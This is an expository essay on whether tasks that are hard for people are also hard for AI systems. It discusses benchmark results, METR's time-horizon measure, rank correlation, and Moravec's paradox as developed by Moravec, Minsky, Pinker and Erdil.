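# Human difficulty as a guide to what AI will find hard

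## What it means for a task to be hard, for people and for machines

Anyone who forecasts artificial intelligence (AI) needs a view on the order in which machines will master tasks. Many forecasters assume, usually without saying so, that machines will start with what nearly everyone finds easy and end with what only a few gifted people can do. This assumption determines which capabilities they expect soon and which they expect much later.

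Results from 2025 fit poorly with the idea that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI. In July of that year, a Google DeepMind system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where about 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Soon afterwards, Alek Safar tested 11 AI systems and five people on pictures of analog clocks. The best system was right 13.3% of the time, and the people were right 89.1% of the time (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*). A few months later, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 388 visual questions of a kind that young children can answer, such as mazes and spot-the-difference pictures. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best system, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On a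 20-question subset, most systems scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is related to the olympiad system but is a different model, so the contrast is between systems of the same period.

All of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them bit by bit to improve the program's outputs on example data. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text often several letters long, and many current models also take in pictures. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark saturates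 when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them.

### Human difficulty

Researchers measure how hard a task is for people by the share of them who fail it, the time it takes them, or the rarity of the skill. *Revelation of Task Difficulty in AI-aided Education* (2022) graded riddles by time. About ten people solved each riddle, and the 20% of riddles with the longest average solution times got the top difficulty grade. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses rarity. It grades a task by how large a group of people must be to have a 95% chance of including someone who gets the task right. A task is at level 0 if one person is enough and at level 1 if it takes ten. Each further level multiplies the group size by ten, up to 100,000 people at level 5.

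Measures of difficulty can disagree about a single task. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05. Among the participants in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 28.3% got this right and 68.1% wrote 10 cents. The problem is hard if measured by the share of people who fail, but it takes little time, since the working fits on one line and the tempting answer comes at once. The skill it requires is also common. *A New Look to a Classic Issue* describes the mathematics needed to check the tempting answer as "rather simple". If 28.3% of people succeed, the chance that ten random people all fail is 0.717 to the tenth power, or about 3.6%. A group of ten is therefore very likely to include someone who solves it, which puts the problem at level 1 of the rarity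 scale, labeled "very low" by its designers.

Failure share and rarity always put tasks in the same order when both are computed from the same answers. But rarity is more useful for tasks that almost everyone fails, because failure shares of 99% and 99.99% look nearly alike, while the rarity scale puts them two levels apart. Ranking tasks by time can produce a different order. Adding up a very long shopping bill by hand takes many minutes, but most adults probably get the right answer eventually, so the task ranks as harder than the bat-and-ball problem by time and easier by failure share.

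How hard a task appears to be for people also depends on who takes the test. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, every group except the one with the least mathematical training was highly likely to solve the bat-and-ball problem. The adult score of 94.1% on BabyVision likewise comes from 16 people who all held at least a bachelor's degree. Scales meant to cover all of humanity have to estimate how most people would do, and the estimates can disagree with the levels that annotators assign. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compared rarity-based levels with success rates for the world population, which were extrapolated with the help of language models. Judged by those success rates, difficulty rose much faster than the assigned level for tasks that mainly demand attention, but hardly rose for comprehension tasks.

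### Machine difficulty

For machines, difficulty can mean the failure rate of a given system, or the date when systems first did the task reliably.

One model's failure rate on a task may be a poor guide to another's. Some BabyVision questions involve following lines through a tangle. People answered all of these correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed 17% of the time, GPT-5.2 failed 44% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 failed on every attempt. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded that the task was nearly solved, or that it was out of reach.

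Dates avoid this problem by counting the best system anywhere, but they need a threshold for "reliably". By the time of Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the top score on the clock test had risen to about 50%, compared with 90.1% for people. Machines had therefore just learned to read clocks if the threshold was 50%, but had not yet learned if it was the human score. Dates also depend on effort, because a task that nobody has tried to automate has no date, however well it might suit machines.

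A task can be easy in one sense and hard in the other. Ordinary search programs have found routes through mazes for decades when given the maze as a grid, so mazes are easy if judged by when machines first solved them. Yet the best system in BabyVision solved only 30% of its maze pictures, while people solved 95%. Much of that gap presumably comes from presenting the maze as a picture instead of a grid, which is a good reason to define the task exactly before calling it hard.

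When every system nearly always succeeds, failure rates can't be used to rank tasks by difficulty. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, had this problem with a set of simple puzzles, so they measured effort instead. For people, they used the median response time of those who answered correctly, and for models, the median number of reasoning tokens behind valid answers. Response times and token counts can't be compared directly, but the rankings they produce can.

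Surface features of a task, such as its length or the rarity of its words, are easier to collect than measurements of its difficulty, but they may be a poor substitute. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) tested such features on a collection of sentence pairs that several people had labelled. Together, the features explained less than 5% of the variation in how much the labellers disagreed, and less than 10% of the variation in how hard the pairs were for neural networks to learn. The study used one dataset and networks that were small and old by 2026 standards, so the result may not carry over to current models.

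### Comparing two orders

Any of these measures can be used to rank tasks from easiest to hardest. The usual way to compare a human ranking with a machine ranking is rank correlation, which ranges from 1 when the rankings match to -1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and is 0 when they show no overall tendency to rise or fall together. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Spearman's version because it depends only on the order of the items, so a ranking based on exam statistics can be compared with one based on error rates.

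Here is an example with five tasks. The ranks are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Task | Rank for people | Rank for machines | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a clock | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Adding up a bill | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The bat and ball | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A calculus question | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| An olympiad problem | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's formula is 1 - 6S / (n(n² - 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n the number of tasks. S is 20 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 - 120/120 = 0.

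The correlation is zero only because one task is badly misplaced. The other four are in the same order in both columns, and six of the ten possible pairs of tasks are in the same order for people and machines. If machines had kept the human order except for swapping the last two tasks, S would be 2 and the correlation 0.9. When a list is this short, it helps to look at which tasks are out of place as well as at the correlation.

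### The ability model

The idea that whoever can do hard tasks can also do easier ones has an exact form, which designers of educational tests call the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker one ability score and each task one difficulty score, and it makes the chance of success depend only on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

If a test-taker has ability 1 and a task has difficulty 0, the gap is 1 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^-1), or 73%. On a task of difficulty 2, the gap is -1 and the chance drops to 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

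A stronger test-taker has a better chance of success on both tasks, but the chance is still lower on the harder one. At ability 3, for instance, the chances are 95% and 73%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(ability - difficulty). Dividing the odds on the first task by the odds on the second cancels out ability and leaves e², or about 7.4, for everybody. The model therefore assumes the same order of difficulty for every test-taker it covers.

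A fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain a grid of right and wrong answers, whether the test-takers are people or machines. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the model to the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They then tested newer models that were not used in the fit, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. Language models do seem to share something like a common order of difficulty, at least on these benchmarks.

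The formula doesn't establish whether people and machines belong on the same scale. Li and colleagues computed the rank correlation between difficulty scores from field tests on students and scores estimated from the errors of language models. A forecaster who applies human difficulty scores to a machine is in effect assuming that such a correlation will be close to 1.

### Two directions of error

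Suppose that machines master the five tasks in the table at a rate of one a year, in the order of the machine column. A forecaster who knows this rate but assumes the human order will expect machines to master clock reading in year 1 and the olympiad problem in year 5. Machines will instead master the olympiad problem, the bill, the bat and ball and the calculus question each one year earlier than forecast, and clock reading four years later than forecast.

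The forecaster underpredicts progress on tasks that are hard for people but suit machines, giving dates that are too late, and overpredicts it on tasks that are easy for people but do not suit machines, where the dates are too early. In this example the errors add up to zero, so the forecaster is right about the average speed of progress but wrong about every task, and checking the average speed would not reveal the problem.

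The ability model can produce the same mistake from one observation. If a system solves half of the tasks at difficulty 2, its ability is 2, and the model predicts that it will pass a task of difficulty -1 about 95% of the time. Someone who had put clock reading at -1 because people find it easy would not have expected a top score of 50%. There is some evidence that people reason this way. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

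The size of these errors depends on how the two orders are related, and there are three main views. The first is that people and machines share one order, so AI progresses from what is easy for people to what is hard for them. The second is that the order is reversed. This claim is known as Moravec's paradox, and *KidVis* (2026) invokes it when discussing AI models' failures on visual tasks that six- and seven-year-olds can do. The third is that machine difficulty has its own causes, so it tracks human difficulty closely on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

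## The view that people and machines share one order of difficulty

A forecaster who holds this view only has to believe that the two orders agree over a wide range, not on every task. Work that takes people a day would then nearly always be harder for machines than work that takes people a minute. There are decent reasons to expect this, and METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has based a well-known measure of AI progress on it.

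### Why the two orders might agree

Long tasks have more steps than short ones, and each step is a chance to fail. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 70-step task about half the time, and a 300-step task about 5% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for a person and a program, so longer tasks should be harder for anything that works in steps.

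Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this argument into a model of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model completes tasks by taking actions such as running code. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data he used, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the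 data.

Later data did not support a constant failure rate. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, put the ratio at about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as it gets further into a task, possibly because agents recover from some of their mistakes. Ord had also pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and a mixture of such tasks produces a falling average rate even if the rate on each task is constant. On either explanation, success drops as tasks get longer, which is all the shared-order view requires. Success drops much more gradually for people, whose ratio is 0.04, though that figure pools people of different skill.

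Language models also learn mostly from the text, images and other traces that people leave behind. Skills that more people have leave more examples, so one might expect models to pick up common skills first. This argument is weaker than the one from steps, because people rarely write down how they do the easiest things. Mineault and colleagues start from the same premise to explain why AI systems have trouble with tasks that look trivial to people.

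A human scale also makes it easier to track progress across benchmarks. Benchmarks saturate within a few years, and a score of 80% on one can't be compared with 40% on another. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, recalls that people used to judge long-run progress by informally comparing the difficulty of old and new benchmarks, and had no single quantity to plot. Human working time is such a quantity, and even someone who has never seen the tasks knows roughly what two hours of work is.

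### How METR measures a time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest include picking out which of four files is a shell script, which takes about 3 seconds, and the longest include speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes 8 hours.

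The researchers first timed skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that suits times differing by large factors. For 21 tasks they had to rely on estimates. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and automatic scoring determined which attempts succeeded.

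METR next fits a curve to each agent's record:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^-(β × (log h - log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The values of h and β are those that best match the agent's successes and failures.

This is the ability model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty score. Because that score comes from people, applying the formula to machines means assuming that they share the human order of difficulty.

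METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), reports that β averages roughly 0.6 on these tasks, with logarithms to base 2. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about one-fifth as long as its horizon.

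### How much human time explains

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models and compared it with the logarithm of the time humans took. This measure of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates (they give 0.80 in the text and 0.83 beside the chart), a correlation of about -0.9.

That relationship is strong partly because the tasks range so widely in length. Most of the models got nearly all of the tasks under a minute right and nearly all of the eight-hour research tasks wrong, so even a predictor that only separated seconds from hours would do well on them.

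Human time is a much weaker guide to difficulty among tasks of similar length. METR's page of new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If each of these tasks were a coin flip for GPT-5, it would succeed on all six runs for only one task in 64. Some two-hour tasks are evidently easy for it and others very hard, for reasons other than how long they take people.

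### The readings so far

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). METR later enlarged its task set, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days, though the points fit a steady exponential trend slightly less well than before.

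In early September 2026, the newest model on METR's page was Claude Mythos Preview, added on May 8. Mineault and colleagues give its horizon as 16 hours, 240 times GPT-4's 4 minutes. But on the day it added the model, METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, researchers need many tasks of about that length, including some the system fails, and tasks that long are expensive to build and time. Because the Mythos Preview measurement is at the very top of the usable range, it is a poor basis for judging whether progress has recently sped up.

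Forecasters have used the measure heavily. The critical essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes it as the main input to the timelines of AI 2027, a scenario that reached millions of people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on many subjects), whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

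| Group | Median forecast of the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Median year for an 80% horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two medians. The longer forecasts also look cautious. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 8 hours around August 2027. The median forecaster in every group expected slower growth.

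### Objections and replies

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are close to being a single kind of task. A critic can accept that programming tasks that take people longer are harder for machines, and still deny that human time is useful for comparing programming with other kinds of task.

In its 2025 follow-up, METR estimated horizons in other domains from published scores. Leading systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or through web pages. At the middle of these ranges, a computer-use task that takes a person two minutes was about as hard for the systems as a programming task that takes a person 100 minutes.

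Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* makes a similar point with OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People scored about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

A defender of the shared order can reply that the horizon for computer use was growing about as fast as the horizon for software, and was only about two years behind. The time people need for a task would then still give the right order within each domain, and a forecaster would need one conversion factor per domain. The gap may also have a narrow cause, such as trouble with clicking accurately. The OSWorld researchers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled, although METR notes that this may not explain the poor results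 on WebArena, where systems could read the web page's code.

This reply fits self-driving less well. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every 3 months for contest mathematics. If those rates continued, the gap would keep widening, and no fixed conversion factor would work. The driving estimate is rough because it relies on reports of how far drivers travelled before the software disengaged.

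On some tasks, length hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long, and still 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take many more steps to answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time people needed seemed to predict the results of GPT-4 Turbo well, but not those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR left results out of its main comparison when the link between length and success was too weak, so the comparison can't show how common such cases are.

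The video result fits poorly with a scale in hours, but it is consistent with the argument from steps, which holds that longer tasks are harder only because they usually involve more steps. METR makes a related distinction when it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions a proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would also keep easily divided work from looking very hard.

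The scale also depends on whose time is measured. On a few issues that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One issue, which only required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the AI models failed it in all 30 runs. The models' overall results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore tells readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. This settles whose time counts, but it makes the scale harder to apply to the work of experienced employees.

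In a LessWrong post of May 2026, *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, researchers at Fulcrum accept that human time is measurable, easy to interpret and fairly steady in its trend, but argue that it probably leaves out too much of what makes a task hard. A clean two-hour task, with a precise goal and a way to check the answer, may be much easier for a machine than a fuzzy one of the same length. Benchmarks contain mostly clean tasks, so horizons may overstate what systems can do in real work. The researchers propose tracking several other features alongside human time. They add that human time is getting hard to measure, because few people will still do long software tasks without AI help.

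Kwa and colleagues had already found evidence for part of this. For each of the longer tasks, they counted how many of 16 "messy" features it had, such as a limited resource or a changing environment. After accounting for task length, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. The average task had 3.2 of these features, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. However, success rates rose about as fast over time on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so the trend METR reported could be right even if the level is too high.

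*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis of four recent models, offers another reply. It used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks on about 25 features, including how close they were to typical training data and how easily an agent could check its work. The features explained little of the variation in the models' performance that human time didn't explain. This is only weak support for human time as a guide to AI difficulty. The author calls the outcome mostly a null result and suspects that the method and data are largely to blame. Nearly all the tasks were automatically scored software work, so a feature that matters greatly elsewhere might have shown little effect here.

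### What the shared order predicts

If people and machines share one order of difficulty, two tasks that are equally hard for people should be about equally hard for machines, even when the tasks have nothing else in common. Systems should become reliable at every kind of task that takes people a minute before they become reliable at any kind that takes people a day. Researchers can test this by ranking a mixed list of tasks by difficulty for people and again for machines. The correlation between the two rankings should be close to 1. Under the other two views, it should be negative or vary from one kind of task to another.

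METR doesn't claim that its curve applies to every kind of task, but someone who believes in a single order of difficulty should be willing to apply it widely. With a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a success rate above 99.9% on tasks that take a person ten seconds, far above the top score of about 50% for reading clocks.

A defender could treat clock reading as a lag, like the one in computer use. This weaker version of the view is still testable. It predicts that systems will master the tasks within a family in the human order, and that each family will stay a roughly constant number of years behind or ahead of the others.

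## The view that the order is reversed

The opposite view is that machines do best at what people find hard and worst at what people find easy. It predicts the failures at clocks and mazes, which count against the view that people and machines share one order of difficulty. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) traces the idea's usual name, Moravec's paradox, to *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible".

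### The machines behind the claim

Moravec had noticed the pattern at least ten years earlier. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he reported that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. His examples of success were a checkers program that sometimes beat champions, a chess program that won the Minnesota Open in 1977, and Mathlab, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that was in many ways better at algebra and calculus than most people experienced in them. Vision programs of the time could do little more than decide whether a screw was at the end of a shaft.

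The contrast became plainer in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their reasoning programs to cameras and robot arms. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, two chess computers at Carnegie Mellon University played at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves, but robots could move the pieces only slowly and unreliably.

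Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, helped build the MIT block-stacking robot. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a chapter of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he describes writing hundreds of small programs to make it work. Even the rule that a builder shouldn't finish a tower with blocks taken from it turned out to be complicated. He concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

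Minsky argued that common sense is hard to program because it takes so many different kinds of knowledge, an explanation that did not involve evolution. A 1956 program solved hard logic problems and a 1961 program solved college calculus problems, but he points out in *Uncommon Sense*, another chapter of the book, that neither contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them much alike. A child who builds a house of blocks has to know about shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and has to keep track of what they have done so far.

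Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, thought that people could hardly expect to make machines do wonders before finding out how to make them do ordinary, sensible things. This order is closer to the human one than to its reverse. The olympiad gold medal counts against it, since AI systems at the time it was won still couldn't read a clock.

The best-known version of the paradox comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Programs had handled hard problems such as proving theorems, beating every chess player below grandmaster, and outperforming most experts at recommending treatments for bacterial infections. The easy problems he had in mind were recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering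 a question.

### Moravec's explanation

Moravec argues that natural selection has organised large parts of the brain very efficiently for seeing and moving, because people and their ancestors have depended on both for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. People are therefore not very good at it, and a machine can match them without much difficulty. People don't notice how good they are at seeing and moving because everyone else, and most animals, can do it too.

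Moravec compared the retina's nerve circuits with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and roughly estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the retina's work. He scaled this up to ten trillion per second for the whole brain. By his reckoning, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

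This makes perception a problem that faster computers can solve. Moravec expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, and robots that combined human perception and movement with superior reasoning between 2030 and 2040. The first forecast was far too early, even though he knew well how hard housework is for a machine. The paradox is only about the order in which machines will master tasks, so he based his dates on a separate guess about computing power.

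### Erdil's argument from the genome

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought Moravec's explanation captured something important but left too much out. For example, basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore set out a longer argument, which he describes as speculative, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024).

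The argument starts from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each one stores one byte, they hold 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per base pair would give 750. Either way, the genome could hold less than a hundred-thousandth of the information in the connections. It can specify the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and how the brain learns, but not the strengths of individual connections. People must acquire most of those by learning during their lives.

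Evolution therefore resembles a search for a good network design and training procedure, in which each lifetime is one training run. This makes it a poor analogy for training a neural network.

Erdil next estimates the size of that run. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. This gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second for the whole brain, about the same as a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30. Multiplying the two gives 10^23 to 10^25 operations to train an adult brain.

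The leading AI systems of 2024 already used more computation than that, and far more data than a person takes in. Erdil assumes that performance depends on computation, data and algorithms (the methods of learning and processing). If AI systems have at least as much computation and data as people, and people still outperform them at many tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

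The brain has better algorithms than AI for only some skills. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do. Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be concentrated in skills that meet two conditions. The skill must be old, because natural selection is slow, and being better at it must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but a good communicator gains little in a species where everyone else is bad at it, so the pressure to improve was weak until human culture began to develop quickly. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first condition.

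Two steps in this argument are open to doubt. Extra time helps evolution only if there is a better design to find, and Erdil concedes that he can't show that there is. His main reason for believing it is that AI systems do badly at some of the old skills, which is what he wants to explain. The claim about data is much easier to defend for text than for movement. A robot that has had less practice than a toddler might be clumsy for that reason alone, even if its learning algorithm were as good as the brain's.

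### Why the pattern surprises people

Erdil thinks people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers surpass the median person or the person judging. When evolution has selected for a skill for a very long time, nearly everyone performs at a similarly high level, so the gap is small and the skill seems easy. Genetic differences could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another, but nobody expects them to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's. People therefore rank chess as harder than language, and language as harder than controlling their muscles, but Erdil believes the true order is the reverse.

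Today's measures of human difficulty have this bias built in. Almost nobody fails to pick up a cup, so the task ranks at the bottom of any scale based on how many people fail or how rare the skill is, however much processing the brain needs to do it.

Erdil turns the same idea into a forecasting rule: the wider the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the earlier AI systems should automate the task. The training has to be equal because otherwise the gap would partly reflect practice. A chess master with 20,000 hours of study will beat a beginner whether or not evolution prepared humans for chess. Erdil says the rule doesn't always work well and offers it as one signal among many. He thinks comparisons with the brain are most useful for tasks that AI systems can't yet do at all, where there may be no trend to extrapolate.

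Nobody has a standard way to compare such gaps between activities, as an exchange in the comments under Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum shows. Stuart Buck objected that people also differ enormously in physical skill, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained. Another commenter replied that walking and running are old activities but gymnastics is not. The fastest marathon took about 2 hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about 9, or 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best players.

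The reply is sensible about which activities count as old, but its numbers are weak evidence. Extra time in a race is different from extra time at a chessboard, and the comparison doesn't meet the requirement of equal training, because the marathon record holder has trained for years and the walker hasn't.

### The predictions, and how they look now

Erdil expected AI to automate four kinds of work relatively early, in whole or in part:

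- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- large parts of senior management that people can do remotely

He expected work that depends heavily on perception and movement to come later, and named car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons as examples. He didn't include teachers and pharmacists in this group, though they usually work face to face, because he thought their jobs required no complex perception or dexterity.

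Nearly two years later, Erdil's clearest success is his prediction about software engineering. The longest time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, rose from about an hour in Ord's 2025 data to roughly 16 hours by May 2026. The mathematical olympiad gold medal came seven months after Erdil's essay. A contest medal is only indirect support for a prediction about research, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI would be late to master mathematical reasoning.

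Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons still do their work largely by hand. The weak results on clocks and BabyVision's puzzles also fit Erdil's view, though looking at a picture of a maze is very different from fixing a pipe.

Driving fits this view less well. It depends on perception and control, so by Erdil's reasoning it should be among the later tasks to be automated. Yet Narayanan notes that driverless cars and trucks are already on the road, and he judges the cars much safer than human drivers. A defender can point out that Waymo, the company Narayanan has in mind, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that METR's estimate for Tesla's software shows much slower progress than in mathematics. Progress in driving may have been slow, but driving was still automated before anything comparable in plumbing or surgery.

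The other two predictions are hard to score. There is no agreed test for whether AI has automated novel writing. Erdil expected AI to make managers much more productive while people kept their management jobs for social and legal reasons, so the fact that people still run companies doesn't count against him.

A simpler rule, that machines will learn work done on a computer before work done with the hands, would have produced nearly the same list without any knowledge of evolution. The two rules differ on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. These tasks are entirely digital, but they require a system to find things by sight and click on them accurately. METR found much shorter horizons on these tasks, which fits Erdil's emphasis on perception better than it fits the simpler rule.

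Pinker's older forecast shows how much this view's predictions depend on which skills count as old. He expected machines to threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, and thought that gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. Applying the same paradox as Erdil, he put understanding a sentence among the problems that are easy for people but hard for machines, and suggested stumping a machine by asking whether zebras wear underwear. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, and a receptionist who mostly answers enquiries looks much less safe than a gardener. Erdil, by contrast, treats language as a recent skill, so he wasn't surprised that fluent chatbots came before capable robots, but he was writing after the chatbots had arrived.

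### Objections and replies

Buck also doubts that there is any paradox. He argues that people think of walking, talking and using their hands as easy because they don't remember the first few years of life, when they had to learn all of it from scratch. A commenter replied that by "easy" people mean that nearly everyone who puts in some effort will acquire the ability. Learning to walk may take a lot of effort, but almost every child with an ordinary upbringing succeeds, whereas the same effort at chess would produce players of very unequal skill.

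Buck is probably right that forgetting explains part of the feeling. It can't explain all of it, because most adults remember learning to drive and still think of driving as easy. His point also doesn't explain why machines have trouble with these skills, only why people misjudge them.

Computer vision is a more serious problem for the paradox. It used to be a standard example of a skill that is easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) greatly improved object recognition. Narayanan observes that people stopped citing vision as an example after that. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but nobody ran them on graphics chips fast enough to show how well they worked until the early 2010s.

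Moravec's defenders can claim some of this as support. In 1978 he blamed the trouble with computer vision on computers being a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, and the breakthrough did need much faster hardware. He was also right about the order in one respect, since machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

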